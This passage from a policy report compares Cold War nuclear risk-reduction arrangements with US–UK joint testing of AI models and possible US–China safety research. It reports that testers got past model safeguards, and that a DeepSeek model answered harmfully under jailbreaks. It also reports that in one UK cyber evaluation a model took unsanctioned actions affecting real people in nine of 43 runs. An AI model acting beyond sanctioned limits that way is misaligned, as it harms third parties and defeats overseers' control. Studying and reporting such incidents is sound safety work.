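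The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more frequent danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. The agreement set rules for how crews should behave near the other side's forces and banned simulated attacks on its ships. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, reports that naval staffs negotiated it in only two nine-day sessions, and credits the speed to the talks' practical nature and the lack of political attention. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to review incidents, according to the summary that FAS reproduces.

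The annual review continued after the good relations of 1972 had faded. In 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Pentagon officials argued over how to respond to an encounter involving the American landing ship *Harlan County*. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), a legal adviser warned that one proposed step would let Moscow claim a breach of the agreement, and argued that the review existed to seek redress for violations. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow to discuss the case, though it declined the more lavish social events.

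The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers grew out of a 1982 proposal by two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, for "crisis control centers" in both capitals. The governments agreed to a more modest version, in which the Centers exchange notices and leave crisis management to diplomats and the hotline, according to the official account published by FAS. This routine use keeps the line working. Staff test it with human contact every two hours, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. They can also send messages that no treaty requires. When American forces went on high alert after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American Center told its Russian counterpart that the alert was not directed at Russia, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*.

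Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the Centers' contribution is difficult to measure, and it is hard to show that any notice prevented a war. There is clearer evidence that the notices survived bad relations. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting both arsenals, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still treats that agreement as a model. A notice is useless, however, if a ministry receives it but doesn't pass it on to radar operators. In January 1995, Russian operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack because Norway's notice, sent weeks earlier, had not reached them.

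### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons it kept in Europe. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, spoke about them publicly at an arms control symposium in Michigan. The United States had good reason to want the Soviet Union to copy the idea, since a Soviet officer acting without orders could have destroyed an American city.

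McNaughton could safely describe the purpose of the locks because their security depended on the codes and on the way engineers built the mechanism into the warhead, and he revealed neither. A lock also adds nothing to a weapon's range or explosive force. It may have some indirect military value, because a government that trusts its locks can spread its weapons among more units. For the United States, the lower risk of unauthorised use probably outweighed any such benefit to the Soviet Union.

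Helping to engineer a weapon lock is riskier than describing locks in general, because advice on fitting one can reveal how a warhead works. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that China asked for such help in the early 1980s. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, carried the request back to Washington after visiting China's Lop Nur test site as a private citizen. The Energy Department refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its legal argument looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance concerns states without nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that China had obtained help with locks from Russia.

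RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the American–Soviet case to AI. It argues that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, but that technical help with safety could also advance Chinese AI. It therefore suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects for cooperation.

### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

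In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow before his defence secretary insisted on 150. Both countries said they observed the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. The stated reason for the delay was doubt that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

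Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion, *q*, from its seismic magnitude, *M*, which they average over many stations:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known yield, in this case American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction is needed because hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. An explosion of the same size therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

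In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. Its scientific panel agreed the next year that the formula for estimating yields needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed the limit, but all of them fall within the scatter expected from a country that kept to it.

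Officials also misrepresented the margin of error. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have yielded as much as 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below and about the same chance of measuring above 600, and a country that cheats cannot control whether its test measures too low or too high.

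Seismologists could estimate yields more accurately by combining different types of seismic wave, whose random errors are independent. Two methods that are each accurate to a factor of two give a combined factor of 1.6, and three give 1.5. Seismologists could also calibrate the formula with Soviet tests of known yield. The original treaty required both sides to exchange such data, but only after ratification, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. The data could have settled the Senate's doubts, which had helped delay ratification.

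President Ronald Reagan wanted a hydrodynamic method, which measures the shock wave close to the explosion. The American version was called CORRTEX.

| | Seismic method | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Waves that reach distant stations | How fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb |
| Access it needs | None, though stations inside the country improve it | Entry to the test site before the explosion |
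| Accuracy | A factor of 2 with one wave type and no calibration; about 1.3 for four Soviet tests whose yields later became public | A predicted factor of 1.3 above 50 kilotons, in familiar rock |
| Main source of error | Geology between the explosion and the station | Position and rock type; an error of one metre can shift an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 |
| Secret tests | Can detect them | No use |

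Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic measurement. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that the administration preferred CORRTEX because CORRTEX could not be used to verify a complete test ban, which the administration opposed. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for such a ban, but a former senior Pentagon official described the same motive after leaving office in 1988.

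### The Joint Verification Experiment

In late May 1988, the American and Soviet foreign ministers signed an agreement in Moscow to compare the methods on two real explosions, one at each country's test site. Both teams would bring their own equipment to each explosion, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

The preparations required access that neither side had given before. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that 34 American technicians were working at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan by the summer, and that six Soviet scientists had been at the Nevada site during three earlier tests. When an American military transport aircraft landed near Semipalatinsk, someone there reportedly asked whether war had started. In the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), an American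 official who took part in the negotiations recalls that there was tension among workers in Nevada and that both delegations included intelligence agents. Each government evidently accepted some risk of spying to get the measurements.

The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August and the one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In Nevada, CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the treaty limit. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that readings from distant Soviet seismic stations indicated a yield of 140 kilotons, as planned. One explosion cannot show which method is better, but the Americans now had to explain an excess reading as measurement error, as the Soviets had been doing for years.

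The experiment led to a new verification protocol in June 1990. Each side could make hydrodynamic measurements of the other's tests if their planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, and could record them at seismic stations inside the other's territory. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the site. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force in December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so the protocol never covered a Soviet explosion.

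Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. These contacts prepared the way for a large joint programme of American and Russian weapons laboratories after the Soviet collapse, in which the Americans helped secure Russian nuclear materials.

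### Exchanges with Chinese weapons laboratories

Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, hoped to do something similar with China. Chinese physicists had visited the laboratory since 1978. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University, gradually put the laboratory in touch with China's weapons scientists and arranged for an American group to visit Lop Nur in 1990. Three of the group's five members were connected with intelligence analysis. The Americans learned about the geology and depth of China's test tunnels, which later helped them estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). In return, the Americans offered expertise in accounting for nuclear material and monitoring arms control.

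The State Department authorised a formal exchange programme in July 1994. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science to build trust, then eventually move on to weapons safety. Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive accidentally goes off at one point. But most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about China's links to Pakistan and North Korea. They restricted the programme largely to nuclear security and arms control, and a group from six government bodies oversaw it. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the partners spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine technologies into one system for protecting nuclear materials.

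The programme ended because of a separate espionage case. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about the W88, an American submarine-launched warhead. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox was investigating satellite launches when it took up the case in October 1998. In its public report in May 1999, the committee said China had stolen information on the W88 and six other warheads. The Arms Control Association reported that China's foreign ministry denied stealing any nuclear secrets.

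Meanwhile the U.S. government had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist born in Taiwan. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information but never with espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised for the way the government had treated him.

An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained secrets by espionage, but had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also pointed to possible benefits of contact between the laboratories. Di Capua, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (1999) that elaborate controls had governed the exchanges from the start. Hecker and Di Capua both had a stake in the programme, but the dates support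 them. The informant came forward a year before its first workshops, so the workshops cannot have been the source of that leak, though the earlier, looser visits are harder to rule out.

China cut off contact with the American laboratories for several years. When Washington proposed in late 2003 to resume contact, General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter saying that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials would agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian and other Chinese weapons scientists had personal reasons to insist, because much of the Chinese public had come to believe that the scientists owed their success to theft.

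Civilian work was easier to revive. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit. In July, NTI co-hosted unofficial talks between experts near Beijing.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Rivals have a reason to warn each other about both nuclear and AI accidents. The Cold War agreements suggest that such warnings are more dependable when the agreement lists the events to report, staff exchange routine messages, and practitioners meet every year to discuss what went wrong, as those from the two navies did. The US and Chinese governments have not publicly described any such arrangements for the channel announced in 2026.

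The comparison with AI is weaker for limits. From 1976 to 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground nuclear explosions and the Soviet Union about 278, or roughly 16 and 20 a year. Stations around the world could detect any test near the limit, and officials could argue about each one. AI models are software, and someone with the weights can copy a model onto many machines without any signal another country could detect. This is one reason proposals for verifying limits on AI training focus on chips and data centres.

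AI also has no unit of measurement equivalent to the kiloton. Both methods used in 1988 tried to measure the same physical quantity, and the two governments had still argued about it for more than a decade. A model's performance depends on the task, the tools it can use and how much computing power it has while it works, so two governments could run the same test and disagree about whether it measured anything dangerous.

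A government is also less likely to be the first to learn of an AI accident than of a nuclear one. The American and Soviet governments owned every weapon the 1971 agreement covered, and their armed forces would normally be the first to learn that something had gone wrong. Governments do not own most advanced AI systems, and an agent can operate from rented computers in a third country, so the government that ought to send the warning may not know that the system came from one of its companies.

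Some AI safety knowledge resembles what McNaughton disclosed. A government could explain how it authenticates an order to shut down an agent without revealing the codes or the model. Training methods are harder to share safely because they can also make models more capable.

The laboratory exchanges may be a closer precedent for American–Chinese work on AI than the hotline. American and Soviet scientists met roughly as equals, but China had conducted about 45 nuclear tests to America's 1,054 and had more to learn. American critics could therefore easily argue that China was gaining more, whatever the United States learned in return. Joint AI research would face the same objection as long as American models lead, and critics can already add an accusation of theft from the dispute over distillation.

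## Joint testing of AI models by American and British institutes

The American and British AI institutes have tested models together since 2024. This is probably the closest working cooperation between two governments on AI risk, but it has depended on the goodwill of companies and of the White House. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them, but it reportedly withdrew the request within weeks.

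### The 2024 memorandum

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, at the time of the first international AI safety summit. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, told the UK Parliament that she and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, had signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a summary of the text, the institutes "intend" to:

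- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts"

The memorandum's wording is non-binding, and the summary mentions no money. The reference to contracts matters because an institute learns about an unreleased model from the company that built it. If the company's terms forbid the institute from sharing something, the memorandum does not override those terms.

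The American and British institutes carried out the promised test of a public model in October and November 2024, with Singapore as a third partner. All three institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The tests covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and knowledge in 14 languages, and specialists met every week to compare results. NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, said the partners wanted to learn how to test jointly. They knew that some of the tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones.

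### Access to unreleased models

The institutes went beyond the memorandum by testing models that were not yet public, which requires the developer's consent. The British institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, according to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The American institute obtained consent later, through agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic that August.

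Each government therefore had separate access to the same models. This made the limits on sharing less of a problem, because neither institute had to give a company's model to the other.

In late 2024 the institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the first exercise as "separate but complementary tests", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) calls the tests parallel. The institutes discussed methods, compared each model with the same older models and published a single report on each exercise. But each institute ran and scored its own tests, so the work falls somewhere between coordination and collaboration.

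### How the tests worked and what they found

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and a set of tools, ran its commands in an isolated virtual computer, and returned each result so it could choose its next step. In the American cybersecurity test of o1, the model had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main score was the share of challenges it solved at least once.

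The British institute used 47 cybersecurity challenges, 32 of them private, and graded them by the skill a person would need to solve them. "Apprentice" level meant one to three years of professional experience. The table shows the best score among the older models in brackets.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
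| Apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving a machine learning model, where 100% is the best human result | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Biology research questions | US | Similar to older models; mostly well below human experts | Similar to the best older models |
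| Biology | UK | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Safeguards against misuse | Both | Testers got past them in most cases | Outside the exercise |

The American and British cybersecurity tests gave opposite results both times. Sonnet did slightly worse than the best older model on the American challenges and better on the British ones, while o1 did better on the American challenges and worse on the British ones. Much of this could be chance. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, gave o1's American score a standard error of 8 percentage points. However, o1 solved every American challenge that any older model solved, plus three more in cryptography, so it did have a small advantage on that set.

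The British comparison is weaker because it rested on only 13 apprentice-level tasks. The upgraded Sonnet had scored 36 per cent at this level in the November report, and it scored 46 per cent in December as one of the older models. The testers may have changed their software or scoring in between, but a ten-point gap on this test clearly means little. (One summary line in the o1 report also gives o1 46 per cent, while the detailed results and NIST's overview give 36.)

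In biology, both models did better when the American testers gave them specialist software. With it, Sonnet beat human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

### What the reports admitted

The institutes had only a "limited period" to test each model. In the report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that ordinary users would probably get more out of the model and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. They also cautioned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

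OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that often made mistakes when using tools, so the testers had to write workarounds and rerun the full set of tests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* notes that a version better adapted to tools might have scored higher. The British institute concluded that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in cybersecurity, because only two of its challenges required expert skill and none required the skill of a government's hackers.

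Nearly all of these weaknesses lead to underestimates, so a high score was good evidence that a model could do something, but a low score was poor evidence that it couldn't. The scores are now of historical interest because models have improved greatly since 2024.

### Software, secrets and clearances

The institutes' most durable shared asset may be Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models. The British institute released it as open source in 2024, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Inspect manages a model's prompts, tools and conversations, and can use another model to grade the answers. The American institute then rebuilt its public cybersecurity challenges to run on Inspect and fixed faults in some of them. With a common framework, either institute can repeat the other's tests without rewriting them, and differences in results are less likely to come from the software.

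The tasks are more sensitive than the software. The British institute kept 32 cybersecurity challenges private, partly to keep developers from training models on them, even by accident, and partly to imitate plausible misuse. It did not publish its biology findings from either exercise, and neither overview gives a reason.

The American institute also had experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency review records of o1's attempts, and health and homeland security officials helped with biology. Judging how much a model would help a real attacker can require classified knowledge, so some of this work needs people with security clearance. Britain and the United States have exchanged secret intelligence since the 1940s and have procedures for clearing staff and protecting each other's documents. The institutes could build on those procedures,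 although clearance from an allied government does not entitle a tester to see a company's secrets.

### New names and new remits

Both institutes had "safety" in their names until 2025. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and leave bias and freedom of speech to others. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI became the main government contact for companies that wanted voluntary testing, and focused on threats to national security.

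These changes did little harm to the technical work, which had already concentrated on cybersecurity and biology. They narrowed the rest of the agenda, which under the 2024 memorandum had included aligning policy on the social side of AI. CAISI's remit included two tasks with a more national purpose: assessing the AI of foreign adversaries and opposing foreign rules that the administration considered a burden on American companies. A British tester might share the first aim, but the second could put the two governments on opposite sides.

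The two institutes continued to work together through these changes. Both tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025, shortly before the American institute changed its name. Later that year OpenAI gave both institutes access to its ChatGPT agent. American testers found security flaws in the agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, and British testers repeatedly probed its protections against biological misuse. The two governments also endorsed the partnership in the technology deal they signed in September 2025.

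On 23 July 2026 the institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 is a model from Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that American agencies later accused of distillation. One test measured whether a model can turn an already identified flaw in a program into a complete attack. The institutes had begun by testing models from their own side with the developers' help, and were now also testing a rival's models.

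British testing had meanwhile become more dangerous. In one evaluation, the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they ran. Although this was a British test, any partner that receives a model without those safeguards has to be trusted to contain it.

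### The 2026 dispute over access

In July 2026, two unnamed people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to decide which organisations could use new American models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

In September Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month Politico revealed that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with Britain before American tests. A British official confirmed the story (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute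 tests*). The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models that the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

A senior American official said the government wanted to protect American systems before partners received the models. The same official also said it was "because they're American companies". The security reason could justify a short delay for any model that is good at hacking, but the second reason would apply to every model and would leave Britain dependent on American permission even where a company was willing to help.

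The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, so the terms of any restored access are unclear.

The American institute was weakening at the same time. It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired, and was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

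CAISSI has also moved closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to have three of its senior officials report to the president's science adviser and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Cairncross's office had asked companies to hold models back from Britain. Some observers expect the move to bring CAISSI more influence and money, while critics fear that politics will shape its findings. British testers may find it harder to treat their American counterparts as independent scientists, though the British institute still describes CAISSI as a technical partner.

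### What joint testing adds

Much of the benefit in 2024 came from having two sets of tests. Either institute's tests alone would have given a misleading impression of how each model compared with older ones in cybersecurity. Two institutes working separately could also have corrected this, but readers would not have known whether they had tested the same version of the model with the same setup. Joint planning removed some of that doubt. It also let the testers deal with o1's faults together and let the American institute use British software. Nobody has published an estimate of how much working together improved the results.

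Neither institute could delay a release. The developers received the findings before launch, but the public reports appeared four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. UK AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Testing can still change a product if the company agrees to act, as the repairs to ChatGPT agent showed. The White House seems to have more influence over timing. CNBC reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, a request made outside the joint testing arrangements.

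### What a rival pair would lack

The United States and China lack most of the conditions that made this cooperation possible. American companies let British officials test unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards removed. They would be very unlikely to do the same for Chinese officials while the US government accuses Chinese firms of distilling American models. Rivals also have no established way to exchange classified information, and sharing private test tasks could show the other side which attacks a government fears.

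The gains would also be harder to balance with China. Most of the models in the British–American exercises came from American companies, while Britain contributed testers, software and money. Washington accepted this arrangement with an ally for two years but still wanted to see the models first in 2026, which fits Grieco's claim that states worry about relative gains even among friends. A Chinese institute in Britain's position would learn about models that Chinese companies were trying to overtake.

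The Llama exercise would be easier for rivals to copy. It used published tests and a model anyone could download, so the participants had few secrets to protect. But neither government would learn much from tests of school mathematics and reading comprehension about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

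## Proposals for American and Chinese research on AI safety

Much safety research does not require access to anyone's newest model, so it may suit rivals better than joint testing. Bucknall and colleagues considered which kinds of safety research two rivals could do together without too much risk. They concluded that work on verification methods and shared protocols carries less risk than infrastructure and evaluations. They left the benefits of cooperation to later research, so a low-risk area is not necessarily worth the effort.

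### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which joint safety research could harm a state that takes part:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could advance the rival's capabilities more than the state's own, through the results or through access to the state's experts and computers.
- It could expose secrets outside AI. For example, researchers who estimate how much damage an AI system could do to a country's networks need to know those networks in detail.
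- It could give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

They then assess these risks in four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or the computers used to train or run it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that researchers use, such as a shared computing cluster or testing frameworks like Inspect. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

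| Area | Advances capability everywhere | Advances the rival's more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate: may require details of chips | Minimal to moderate: a hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal, though states can bend standards to their own advantage |
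| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate: may reveal details of national systems | Moderate: partners can misuse computers or tamper with software |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate: may teach ways to get more out of a model | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: higher if a partner gets access to a model |

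Verification reveals relatively little because it confirms claims that a developer has already made. For example, checking whether a company trained a model on a particular dataset reveals less than trying to find out what data it used. Protocols reveal even less, since they mostly record what both sides already know.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. Computers bought for safety experiments can also train new models, although a partner using the same machines might notice. Evaluations pose a risk because testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and developers can use the same techniques in products. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models.

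These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and each covers a wide range of projects. For example, a test for biased answers is an evaluation but carries little risk. Two of the researchers also work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, so they have some interest in finding subjects for cooperation.

### Proving how much computing a training run used

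One way to limit AI is to cap the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. If the United States and China agreed on a limit at that level, each would want evidence that the other's companies were keeping to it. The number of operations, C, is

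C = n × p × u × t

where n is the number of chips, p is the most operations a chip can perform per second, u is the fraction of that maximum it achieves, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose a developer declares that it used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent of their maximum for 90 days. C is then about 3.1 × 10²⁵, less than a third of the limit. To reach the limit, the developer would have to run the same chips for about 290 days, or run about 32,000 of them for 90 days.

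A joint project would look for a way to prove those figures. In one possible design, the chips log their own activity and regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. An inspector later picks a few short stretches of the training run, repeats them on a machine both sides trust, and checks that the results match the fingerprints.

For a standard language model, C can also be checked against the model's size and training data, because it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the data. The declared run would fit a model with 300 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens. But many companies keep both numbers secret, so even this simple check would require them to disclose confidential information.

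The project does well on the two capability risks. Bucknall and colleagues think methods for proving how much computing a run used would probably not help anyone build a better model. The risk of exposing secrets is greater, because chip logs may require detailed knowledge of the hardware. Some researchers are working on methods that do not depend on the chip's design, which would also suit Chinese industry as it tries to replace American chips with its own.

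A partner that helped write the software could also sabotage it by leaving in a flaw that hides part of its own computing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders who find faults. However, these methods are at an early stage, and someone might tamper with the chips themselves. Inspectors would also need other evidence, such as spot checks on chip shipments, partly to make sure the developer had no undeclared chips elsewhere.

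### A shared test for biological weapons knowledge

An American and a Chinese institute could instead write a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Both countries have reason to want such a test, but the project would raise problems under all four risks. The methods that draw out a model's full knowledge could improve other models. A numerical score would also let anyone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress. The questions themselves could reveal which steps a government's experts consider hardest, and running the test on a partner's unreleased model would require access to it.

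The institutes might also disagree about what to measure. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared documents available in early 2024. Biden's order measured risk by how much a model would add to what a person could already do with the internet. The closest Chinese equivalent, a set of tests by a state-linked think tank, treated hazardous chemicals as a type of prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model that refused every question about pathogens would pass a content test but could still be dangerous by the American measure if a user found a way around the refusals.

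In a safer version, each government would keep its own test questions. The institutes could agree on how to score answers, how to recruit human experts for comparison and how much help from a model should count as dangerous. Each would then write and run its own test. This is easier because most of the work would be on protocols rather than evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early experiments with sealed computing environments that keep test data private. One institute could run its questions on another's model in such an environment, but the model's owner would have to accept a score without seeing the questions.

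### Whether safety research spreads capability

The main objection to joint work is that safety research also improves products, so an American laboratory that shares it helps its Chinese competitors. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good test of this. Once people have chosen between pairs of answers, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices:

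probability that people prefer answer a to answer b = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

If a scores 2 points more than b, the reward model predicts that people will choose a 88 per cent of the time. Finally, developers adjust the original model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The objection is correct about RLHF itself, because the same procedure can make a model both safer and more useful. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests if people prefer refusals, and to write clearer code if they prefer that. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

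This objection is much weaker against research on proving how computing power is used or defining an incident, because that work does not involve training models. It also matters less when both sides already know a technique. Researchers at Peking University published a variant of RLHF called Safe RLHF in 2023, so an American partner would reveal little by sharing the basic idea. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harmlessness with separate models. In principle, partners could share the work on harmlessness and keep the rest private, although a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests is also easier to sell.

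Who gains the capability matters as well. Take the earlier example of a safety project worth 3 to each state, where the leader, A, subtracts half of B's gain from its own. If the project also brings A extra capability worth x and B extra capability worth y, its value to A is

3 + x − ½(3 + y) = 1.5 + x − ½y

When x and y are equal, the side effect makes the project more attractive to A. When x is zero, A should refuse once y exceeds 3, as before. So A has most to lose when it teaches B something A already knows, and much less when the two discover something new together. The formula leaves out the danger to everyone else if AI in general becomes more capable, so Bucknall and colleagues treat that as a separate risk.

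Another reply is that a rival's unsafe models are dangerous to the leader too. In American government tests in 2025, one DeepSeek model gave harmful answers 94 per cent of the time when testers used common methods for getting around safeguards, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. Americans would benefit if Chinese developers closed that gap, though the benefit is smaller for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to remove the safeguards.

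The objection is a good reason to keep the newest training methods out of joint projects, but not to avoid verification or protocols.

### How much researchers already publish together

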